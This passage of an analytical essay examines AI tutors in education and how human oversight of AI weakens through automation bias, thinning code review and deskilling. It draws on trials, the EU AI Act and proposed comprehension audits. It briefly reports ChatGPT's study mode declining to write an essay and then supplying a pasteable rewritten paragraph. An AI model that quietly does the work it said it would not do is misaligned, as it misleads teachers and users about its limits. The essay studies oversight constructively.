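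About 45% of students who had used the Socratic tutor mainly sought understanding from the chatbot, compared with 17% of students who had not used the tutor. The overall difference between the groups is statistically significant (p = 0.017). Project teams with more students who sought understanding did better in an oral exam than teams with more students who mainly fixed errors. But a similar share of each group used the chatbot mainly to get code written, so the Socratic tutor did not reduce the use closest to passive acceptance.

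The comparison also lacks a group that used an ordinary chatbot from the start, so it is unclear whether the Socratic tutor encouraged students to seek understanding or the other tutor discouraged it. To make students think about their questions, the other tutor suggested better wordings for their requests, but students could accept these without much thought. In the last session, they copied 17 of its 35 suggestions directly.

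The evidence on learning is mixed too. The first two sessions showed no clear difference between the groups. In the third, the Socratic group gained 0.72 SD more, but it had started 0.52 SD behind on the pretest and finished only about 0.2 SD ahead. The participants were volunteers from a single graduate course, and the study doesn't report results by prior skill, so it gives little idea of how weaker students would do. Brender and colleagues also found that students rated the Socratic tutor as less helpful for learning than the other tutor, so many might not have chosen it.

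## Who takes up guided help and who goes around it

People in Asher and colleagues' experiment could hardly avoid the Socratic tutor. Students elsewhere can ignore a tutor, press it for the answer or open another chatbot. If motivated students use a tutor more than others do, it can widen the gap even when everyone who uses it benefits equally. As an approximation:

Effect on a group = share who use the tutor as intended × benefit to those who do

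Suppose the benefit is 0.24 SD, the size of the Socratic tutor's advantage. In this invented example, 60% of motivated students use the tutor as intended, but only 15% of unmotivated students do.

| Uptake and benefit | Motivated students' gain | Unmotivated students' gain | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 15% use it, same benefit | 0.60 × 0.24 = 0.144 SD | 0.15 × 0.24 = 0.036 SD | +0.108 SD |
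| 60% of both groups use it, same benefit | 0.144 SD | 0.144 SD | 0 |
| 60% and 15% use it, unmotivated users benefit four times as much | 0.144 SD | 0.15 × 0.96 = 0.144 SD | 0 |

If motivated and unmotivated students take up the tutor at the same rate, it doesn't widen the existing gap or close it. With unequal uptake, the unmotivated students who use the tutor would have to gain 0.96 SD to keep the gap from growing, more than the Harvard physics students gained from their tutor. The formula assumes that students who ignore the tutor neither gain nor lose.

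### A tutor that students seldom asked

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) measured uptake of Khanmigo over two school years. Khanmigo is a chatbot on the practice website Khan Academy that gives hints and asks questions instead of supplying answers. In 18 middle schools in Tennessee, students who were behind in mathematics were already scheduled for daily remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes. The researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades in each school to spend these sessions on Khan Academy with Khanmigo. The other grades kept their usual mix of teaching and other software.

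Students in the chosen grades practised on Khan Academy for about 30 minutes a week. Across both years, they gained about 0.06 SD a year more than the others, just short of statistical significance. In the second year alone, they gained 0.08 SD more, which is statistically significant.

Message records for 563 students in the second year show that 96% tried Khanmigo at least once. But the median student wrote to it on only a third of practice days, and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. The 10% of students who used it most wrote to it in at least half of their sessions with mistakes, while the 10% who used it least did so in under 4%.

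Only 14.5% of students' messages to Khanmigo contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Bare answers to Khanmigo's questions made up 39%, and clicks on suggested prompts made up 24%. The rest were off-topic or showed little effort, such as "idk" or a request for the answer. A guiding question may need only a bare answer, so students were probably thinking in more than 14.5% of their messages.

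The gains probably came mostly from practice. Oreopoulos and Low estimate a benefit of about 0.007 SD per hour, within the range that earlier research found for Khan Academy without an AI tutor. Students who mastered more skills improved more, but among students who had mastered the same number, those who chatted more with the tutor did no better.

Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, emphasises a larger figure of 0.14 SD in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. The researchers calculated it by dividing the second-year gain by the share of the year that students in the chosen grades spent in the remedial programme, about 60%. That share includes students who attended the sessions but never wrote to Khanmigo, so 0.14 SD does not measure the benefit of talking to the tutor.

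The trial provides little evidence on whether the programme widened the gap between stronger and weaker students. Students who started one standard deviation higher gained an extra 0.013 SD per term, with a standard error of 0.040. That error is as large as the average gain of 0.04 SD per term, so either group could have benefited much more than the other. Oreopoulos and Low do not report whether stronger students wrote to Khanmigo more often. However, the schools offered the programme only to students who were behind, so any gain should have brought them closer to classmates outside it.

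Evidence from younger children suggests that stronger students use AI tutors more. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports two trials in which 355 elementary-school pupils had scheduled time on an AI reading platform. Among those meant to work on it alone, only 61% in one district and 53% in the other ever used it. Pupils who did were more likely to be high achievers and less likely to receive special education, although teachers may have deliberately given some children other work.

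Students may also benefit unequally from the help they use. Oreopoulos and Low cite a study of Khan Academy in which weaker students learned less from each hour of practice. If the same is true of AI tutors, weaker students would both use guided help less and learn less from each hour of it.

### How students get around the guidance

Developers often test AI tutors on benchmarks, collections of sample conversations in which the student usually cooperates. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (Neagu, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared four benchmarks with five sets of chats between students and chatbots on real learning tasks, more than 9,000 chats in all.

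A language model scored every turn on two scales. The scaffolding score was high when the tutor asked guiding questions, addressed the student's particular mistake and gave small hints without revealing the answer. The uptake score was high when the student answered the tutor's question or tried the step it suggested, and low when the student ignored the tutor, demanded the answer or changed the subject. The researchers averaged the scores for each chat and converted uptake to a scale from −1 to 1.

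| Source of the chats | Average scaffolding (1 to 5) | Average uptake (−1 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Four benchmarks | 3.02 to 3.97 | 0.59 to 0.80 |
| Guiding chatbot on Khan Academy, selected examples | 4.05 | 0.68 |
| Guiding chatbots used by university students, two sets | 2.43 and 2.86 | 0.36 and 0.30 |
| Chatbots without guiding instructions, two sets | 1.67 and 1.41 | −0.02 and −0.07 |

In two of the benchmarks, language models played the students, which helps explain the cooperation. But another benchmark recorded real pupils with human tutors, and their uptake averaged 0.76. Neagu and colleagues suggest that students feel some duty to answer a person but can ignore a chatbot without seeming rude. The comparison cannot confirm this, because the pupils with human tutors were at school and the students with low uptake were at university.

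Among the guiding chatbots, chats with more scaffolding tended to have somewhat higher uptake (a correlation of 0.35). The scaffolding may not have caused the higher uptake, because students who resist guidance can also get a chatbot to give less of it. In one chat, the tutor kept offering hints until the student insisted on the answer, and then supplied it. The uptake scores are also approximate, since two people who reviewed 282 chats agreed with the language model's scores 79% of the time.

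Many students bypass a tutor's guidance when the tutor lets them. *TutorTrace* (2026) describes a programming assistant, studied by Kapoor and colleagues, whose "See Solution" control switched off its guardrails. Half of the 885 students used the control on at least one problem, but only 14% used it on all three. Many students therefore bypassed the guidance on some problems but not others, which fits the view that passive acceptance varies with the task.

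A guided mode can also do a student's work after declining to do it. In Edutopia's *Putting ChatGPT's Study Mode Through Its Paces* (2026), a college writing teacher describes asking study mode for help with an essay. It declined to write the paper but later rewrote the teacher's opening paragraph as an "example" that a student could paste in. This was one person's test, and OpenAI may have changed the product since.

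### From 5 percent to 50 percent

Low uptake was a problem in education software before chatbots. Laurence Holt named it in *The 5 Percent Problem* (Education Next, 2024). A Khan Academy study of 99 school districts had reported a gain of 0.26 SD for students who used the website as recommended, for at least 30 minutes a week, but only 4.7% of students did so. If nobody else gained anything, the average gain would be about 0.012 SD. Even the 0.26 SD may overstate the website's effect, since students who choose to practise more are probably more motivated.

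Holt warned that such programs may widen gaps, but the evidence he cites is mixed. In Washington, DC, the heaviest users of the program Zearn were more likely to come from richer areas, while the Khan Academy study found no particular pattern. Low uptake does not always mean low motivation. One student clicked every answer because she did not understand a question that told her to "isolate the variable". In another class, few students watched the explanatory videos because the program counted each one as a hint and deducted points. A study of a third program found that use depended more on teachers and schools than on students' preferences, which suggests that schools can raise it.

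In *The 50 Percent Problem*, Riley (2026) replied that generative AI reverses Holt's problem, because students adopt it without encouragement and many use it to avoid the work. Riley's evidence is the study of Chinese secondary schools in which homework scores rose and exam scores fell. About 80% of the students started using AI between 2023 and 2025.

The 50% figure is less certain than the name suggests. Riley's original post said that half of all students had handed over their homework completely. A later version, *The Penalty Students Pay for Using AI* (2026), says half of those who used AI, or about 40% of all students. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) estimate in the study itself, *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, that roughly 80% of AI users behaved as if they were outsourcing homework, or about 64% of all students. They inferred this from high scores on homework finished exceptionally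 fast.

Holt and Riley can both be right, since students may ignore software that makes them work but eagerly adopt software that gives them the answers. Widespread copying does not necessarily widen the gap, however. Strömberg and colleagues found especially large losses among high-achieving students, which would narrow the gap by bringing them closer to everyone else. There were signs of the same pattern in the Turkish trial.

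### Ways to raise uptake

An optional guided mode mainly reaches students who already want guidance. Khan compared waiting for students to use Khanmigo with sitting at the back of a classroom until someone asks for help. "Some will; most won't," he said, according to WSB-TV's *Khan Academy's founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*.

When guidance is the default, students have to act to leave it. Kapoor and colleagues' assistant worked this way, and half of the students never used the option to leave. Simply putting the tutor on the screen seems to do much less. In January 2026, Khan Academy made Khanmigo open automatically soon after an exercise page loaded, and Oreopoulos and Low detected no change in how often students wrote to it. But they had no comparison group for this change, and the students had already ignored the chat icon for months. A default also affects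 only one product, not the ordinary chatbot on a student's phone.

A tutor can instead step in after a mistake without waiting for a question. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) tested this for one class period with more than 6,000 students in the same Tennessee district. After a student's first mistake, the tutor led them through the solution step by step. Students without the tutor used the same software and saw a worked solution. In each group, some randomly chosen students had to get three answers in a row right before moving on.

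Among students who had to meet this requirement, those with the tutor were 8.5 percentage points more likely to get the next question right after a mistake. A week later, 40.2% of those with the tutor correctly answered a question on the first exercise they had practised, compared with 37.0% of those without it (p = 0.065). The requirement alone made students practise more but did not raise their later scores. The later test had only four questions, so it is a poor measure of whether weaker students gained more.

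Oreopoulos and Low report that Khan Academy has since redesigned Khanmigo to start on its own during practice. In Khan Academy's own product tests, offering students a review of skills they had not yet mastered raised success on the next problem by 2.7%. Such reviews could help weaker students most, but the tests covered only students who were already using the tutor.

Supervision can get students to practise, but it does less to make them talk to the tutor. Students in the Tennessee remedial sessions practised for half an hour a week, whereas students often do almost none when such software is voluntary. However, they still sent the tutor no message after most mistakes. In Robinson and colleagues' trials, some pupils worked in small groups with a human tutor, who encouraged them but did not teach reading. This added one minute of use a week in one district and about four in the other, far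 below the recommended 30, and did not improve reading scores.

Assessment without AI gives students a reason to learn, whichever assistant they use, but it may not be enough to change how they study. Many students still took answers despite graded exams in the Turkish trial and monthly closed-book exams in the Chinese schools. Perhaps students do not notice how little they are learning. Short tests without AI during practice would show them sooner, but they would need to see the results and have time to change their approach.

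### The case against compulsion

If too few unmotivated students choose guidance, a school could require everyone to use it. One objection is that students sometimes have good reasons to refuse. Neagu and colleagues point out that a student who ignores the tutor's question to ask a different one may be taking charge of their own learning. Another student may have been stuck for hours and need a direct answer to continue. Researchers who study help-seeking distinguish asking for just enough help to carry on from asking someone else to do the task, but the chat alone does not always show which one a student is doing.

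Guidance also takes time. In Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues' experiment, students with the tutor took nearly three minutes longer to reach their next correct answer after a mistake, and they got through fewer questions in the lesson. The extra time may be worthwhile for someone learning the topic, but not for someone who only needs a formula for another task. Guidance can also feel pointless. One student asked Khanmigo for the answer, saying the exercise had already been marked wrong. As with cognitive forcing functions, the students who most need the help may resent it.

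Students who resent a tutor can easily switch to another. In *Guardrails or Roadblocks?* (2026), 132 programming students each used one of four assistants. Of those given a Socratic assistant with full context, 23% also used another chatbot, compared with 9% to 15% in the other groups. The difference is not statistically significant, and the 23% is only seven students. Students whose Socratic assistant lacked that context did not use other chatbots unusually often, so the questioning alone may not explain the higher rate.

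The uptake formula must also subtract the losses of students who switch to an ordinary chatbot. Suppose a requirement to use the tutor gets some students to really use it, and they gain 0.24 SD. It also leads others, who would have worked alone, to copy from an ordinary chatbot, and they lose 0.19 SD, as students with the plain chat did in Turkey. Four new users would then gain about as much as five copiers lose, so the requirement could produce slightly more copiers than new users without lowering the average score.

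But students who use a tutor only because they have to may type guesses until it lets them continue. If each gained only 0.05 SD, it would take almost four of them to offset the loss from one student who switched to copying. Teachers can limit switching during a supervised lesson but have little control over it at home, so compulsory guidance is easier to justify for classwork than for homework.

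## What the gap means for human oversight of AI

A student who copies a wrong answer usually suffers the consequences themselves, but when a doctor accepts a wrong diagnosis from an AI system, or an engineer approves its faulty code, the consequences fall on patients or customers. The doctor and the engineer are overseeing AI, because they decide whether to use its output, and they can do this actively or passively.

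### Checking an output and finding the error

To catch an error, a reviewer has to check the output that contains it and then recognise what is wrong:

Catch rate = chance of checking × chance that a check finds the error

In an invented example, active reviewers check 80% of outputs and find 70% of the errors in them, so they catch 56% of all errors (0.8 × 0.7). Passive reviewers check 20% of outputs and find 40% of the errors in them, so they catch 8% (0.2 × 0.4). Active reviewers catch seven times as many errors because they check four times as many outputs and are 1.75 times as likely to find an error in the outputs they check.

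If people do half of their reviewing actively, they catch 32% of errors on average. If they do only 30% of it actively, they catch 22.4%. They then miss 30% of the errors they used to catch, even if everyone is still able to review as well as before.

The formula can also be used to compare remedies. A cognitive forcing function mainly raises the chance of checking. If it made passive reviewers check 80% of outputs without improving their skill, they would catch 32% of errors. If training instead gave them the skill of active reviewers but didn't change how often they checked, they would catch only 14%. In practice the two chances affect each other, since someone who knows a subject can often tell which outputs look suspicious and check those.

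### Ironies of automation

People need practice to stay good at finding errors, and automation takes much of that practice away. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in industrial plants. Engineers automate a process because a machine controls it better than a person does, then ask a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But operators learn to run a plant by running it, so they lose the skill when the machine does the routine work, and they still have to take over when the situation is difficult.

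Bainbridge also noticed that most of the people supervising automated plants at the time had run plants by hand before, and that their successors would not have that experience. The most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators would rarely have to step in. Bainbridge suggested giving operators regular turns at manual control, or practice on a simulator.

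Senior engineers who review AI-written code today resemble those first operators, because they learned by writing and fixing code themselves. Their successors may get less of that practice. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, developers who had an assistant fell furthest behind those without one on debugging.

The best-known evidence from working professionals comes from colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021, the clinics introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, and they used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared roughly the three months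 before the software was introduced with the three months after.

| Examinations | Number | Found at least one adenoma or cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After it arrived, software off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After it arrived, software on | 734 | 25.3% |

The doctors' detection rate without the software fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the software become less focused and less motivated when it is off.

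The study had no comparison group of clinics without the software, so something else that changed that winter could explain the fall. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 after Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long each examination lasted. They adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the later patients may have differed in other ways.

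The last row of the table strengthens this doubt. In randomised trials, such software raised detection by about 8 points on average, yet the Polish doctors found adenomas slightly less often with it than they had before it arrived. Perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the trials exaggerated the software's benefit because the doctors in them had already become worse at working without it.

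If the software did cause the fall, it may have narrowed the gap between clinics by making the best ones worse. The highest initial rate, 39.7%, fell by 12.1 percentage points, while the two lowest fell by less. But as the researchers point out, an unusually high rate tends to fall back towards the average anyway.

A later study in Norway found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with similar software. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before that period and 27.2% after it. For inexperienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software and was 36.3% after its removal. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients,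 that final rate was not clearly different from the initial one.

Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. Their results also don't rule out a fall of about 5 points among experienced doctors. The less experienced doctors gained many months of practice during the study, which could have hidden a loss caused by the software.

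### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Randomised trials provide better evidence of what happens when the AI is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan. All the doctors had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

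*When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, reports that about 70% of the 44 doctors consulted the recommendations, and that those given flawed ones scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The course evidently did not fully protect them from bad advice. It may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained doctors to compare them with. The trial also had no group working without ChatGPT, so it shows that wrong advice is worse than ordinary advice but not how the doctors would have done alone.

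The review *Augmentation or erosion?* discusses a study by Dratsch and colleagues that gives the clearest result on experience. Radiologists assessed mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast, alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system.

| Accuracy | Least experienced | Most experienced | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion right | 79.7% | 82.3% | 2.6 points |
| Suggestion wrong | 19.8% | 45.5% | 25.7 points |

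A hospital that looked only at cases where the AI was right would see almost no difference in accuracy between its newest and most experienced radiologists. The gap is ten times larger when the AI is wrong. Experience seems to protect radiologists from the AI's mistakes, though the researchers could not assign it at random. Even the most experienced radiologists were wrong in more than half of the cases where the AI was wrong.

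*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found a similar pattern in a simulation with 20 radiology residents. The odds of automation bias were about a tenth as high among residents with more training as among juniors. The size of that effect is very uncertain with so few people, and the residents read written descriptions instead of images.

### More code than people can read

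Software engineers now face the problem on a much larger scale. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), which cites the company's stock-market filing. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. If closely reading a day's code took an engineer half an hour in 2024, it would now take more than 22 hours at the same pace.

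Some engineers say they have stopped trying to understand their code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". It also quotes an Anthropic employee who describes days when everything breaks and the employee cannot work out why.

The most detailed record of the change comes from a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its engineers' output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026 and counted their pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before the company adopts them. The average developer made 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The paper's main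 estimate is that AI raised each developer's output by about 46%, though some of its other methods gave smaller effects, one of them about 14%. The cause of the remaining growth is uncertain.

The company's pull requests roughly tripled, but it had only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote any comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share that received an automated review rose from 19% to 84%. The table applies the human-review shares to the growth in volume, starting from 100 pull requests in early 2025.

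| What human reviewers did | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

Reviewers commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed grew ninefold. The typical pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines. A reviewer who approves a change without commenting may have read it closely and found nothing wrong, but a reviewer whose workload has doubled has less time to read each change.

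Bodkin and colleagues found a similar pattern in public software projects run by 224 organisations working on AI. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the typical regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier rate for code with signs of AI use, and to 46% for other code. Because output nearly tripled while comments per line fell by more than half, the total amount of comment hardly changed. Human attention seems to have stayed roughly fixed as the amount of code grew. Fewer comments per line could also mean that the code contained fewer faults, or that automated tools had already dealt with the minor ones.

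*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed 239 code reviewers, and 77.8% said they have had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common.

### What a steady revert rate can show

The thinner review at He and colleagues' company did not lead to more reverts (changes that undo an earlier one), and reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. This is good evidence against a sudden wave of serious, obvious failures, because engineers would have reverted many of the changes that caused them.

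Reverts are much weaker evidence of how well people review. A revert happens only if a change contains an error, reviewers miss it, someone notices it later, and that person decides to undo the change instead of repairing it. Several of these factors can change at once and offset each other, as in these invented cases.

| Per 100 changes | With an error | Caught in review | Missed in review | Later reverted | Left in the software |
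|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Better code, useless review | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Same code, weaker review, fewer errors noticed later | 10 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 6 |

All three rows have a revert rate of 2%. In the second row, reviewers no longer catch any errors, but the rate is the same because the AI has halved the number of errors. The software is no worse than before, but the company has lost a safeguard that it would need if a future model made more mistakes. In the third row, errors build up because fewer people know the code well enough to notice them. There could be a fourth case, in which automated reviewers catch the errors that people used to catch. The software would then be as safe as before, but the people responsible for it would get less practice.

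Even if the error rate stays steady, the number of errors also grows with the number of changes. With three times as many changes, the company in the first row would have about three times as many errors left in its software.

The researchers also looked for other warning signs. Developers who submitted an AI-written change were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. But fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold while pull requests overall grew 1.8-fold, and the researchers could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones made by AI. They warn that their measures miss outages, security flaws and code that will be hard to change later. To measure how well reviewers catch errors, the company would have to plant some.

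### Practice at finding rare errors

A better AI system makes fewer errors, which helps its users but gives its overseers less to learn from. Suppose a reviewer checks 5,000 outputs a year and catches errors at the rates in the earlier example.

| Outputs with an error | Errors in a year | Caught when working actively | Caught when working passively |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 280 | 40 |
| 1% | 50 | 28 | 4 |
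| 0.1% | 5 | 2.8 | 0.4 |

At the lowest error rate, a passive reviewer catches one error every two and a half years, and so has almost no chance to learn what the system's mistakes look like. Each month without finding an error makes checking seem less worthwhile. The table's last row is probably too optimistic, because the catch rates are held fixed and not adjusted for the prevalence effect.

Fewer errors may still get through even if people catch a smaller share of them. If the error rate falls from 1% to 0.1% and the average catch rate falls from 32% to 10%, the share of outputs with an uncaught error drops from 0.68% to 0.09%. That tradeoff is good for most everyday uses, but it is worse if output grows faster than reliability. With 45 times as much code and a tenth of the errors per line, engineers would have 4.5 times as many errors to find, spread among ten times as much correct code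 per error.

Organisations can replace some of the lost practice by planting errors, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. If a manager planted 100 errors a year, the reviewer in the last row of the table would see 105 errors instead of five, and the manager would learn what share of them the reviewer catches. However, people can only plant the kinds of error they have thought of, and a new model may fail in ways nobody has seen.

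### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires companies that make "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These include systems used to select job applicants, grade students or help diagnose patients. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The article also mentions automation bias by name and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it, especially when the system's recommendations inform a person's decision. Under a separate article, organisations that use such a system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

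Awareness of automation bias may not be enough, since flawed advice still lowered the scores of the trained doctors in Pakistan. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, and Bodkin and colleagues note that it doesn't clearly specify how much they have to understand. A company could show its staff a slide about automation bias without checking whether they notice errors.

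The article is stricter about systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces. With some exceptions, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If their misses are unrelated, adding the second person raises the catch rate from 56% to 81% when both work actively, but only from 8% to 15% when both work passively.

Article 14 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The actual dates depend on the final form of that change.

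Bodkin and colleagues propose a tougher test, a "comprehension audit", for companies that build advanced AI. Independent experts would pick a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help, much as examiners question a doctoral student. If nobody could explain an important part, the company would have to pause any release that depended on it. The threat of an audit might also lead people to check their work more. Bodkin and colleagues cite an experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias.

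The auditors would need to examine only a sample. If a team fails to understand a share f of its work, n random audits find at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. A 99% chance of finding one takes 17 audits when f is 25% and 90 when f is 5%. No leading AI company has tried the method, so nobody knows how reliably auditors could tell real understanding from a well-rehearsed answer.

### A few experts or many overseers

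People who accept that most users will be passive can still hope that a few trained experts, helped by AI tools, will be enough to oversee AI. The catch-rate example is a good argument for this. If reviewers' misses were unrelated, it would take about ten passive reviewers to catch as many errors as one active reviewer. In practice, passive reviewers would tend to miss the same hard cases, so even more than ten might not be enough. It would be cheaper to train and pay one person properly. Society also already relies on small groups of licensed specialists to run nuclear plants.

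Sampling also lets experts supervise far more work than they could read, but it works best for common faults. If a fault affects one output in 1,000, experts would have to examine about 4,600 random outputs for a 99% chance of seeing it at least once, even if they always recognised it. AI tools can direct them to suspicious cases, but those tools may share the blind spots of the system they check. Bodkin and colleagues argue that AI review cannot replace human understanding until someone shows it is adequate.

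Many errors would also never reach an expert. The Kenyan shopkeepers in Otis and colleagues' experiment had to judge whether general business advice suited their own customers, and no central team could have done that for them. Similarly, a nurse who knows a patient's record is out of date can catch errors that a central team could not. Specialists can test whether an assistant is reliable on average, but they cannot see most of the situations in which people use it.

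Even a small group of experts also needs beginners who can eventually replace those who retire. In a hypothetical profession with 1,000 experts, suppose that 40 retire each year and that a beginner needs ten years of ordinary work to replace one. If employers give that work to AI and stop hiring beginners, the number of experts stays the same for a decade because people already in training replace those who retire. Then it starts to fall. Even if employers immediately start hiring beginners again, only 600 experts will remain by the time those beginners are trained ten years later. Any skill that takes years to learn has this kind of delay.

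Employers could train experts without having them do the ordinary work, for example on simulators or on old cases with the AI switched off. A profession that did this well might manage with far fewer beginners, though it would have to pay for practice that beginners used to get by doing the job. It would also have to choose its trainees before anyone could know which ones would become good at finding errors.

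The case for a broad base of people who can check AI answers is stronger, mainly because the few experts depend on that base and spotting many errors takes knowledge of local facts. Not every user has to check every answer. Companies can leave much of the routine checking of widely used software to specialists and automated tests. Hospitals, schools and small firms need people on site who can tell when an answer does not fit. To keep that skill, those people need regular work without AI or practice at finding planted errors.
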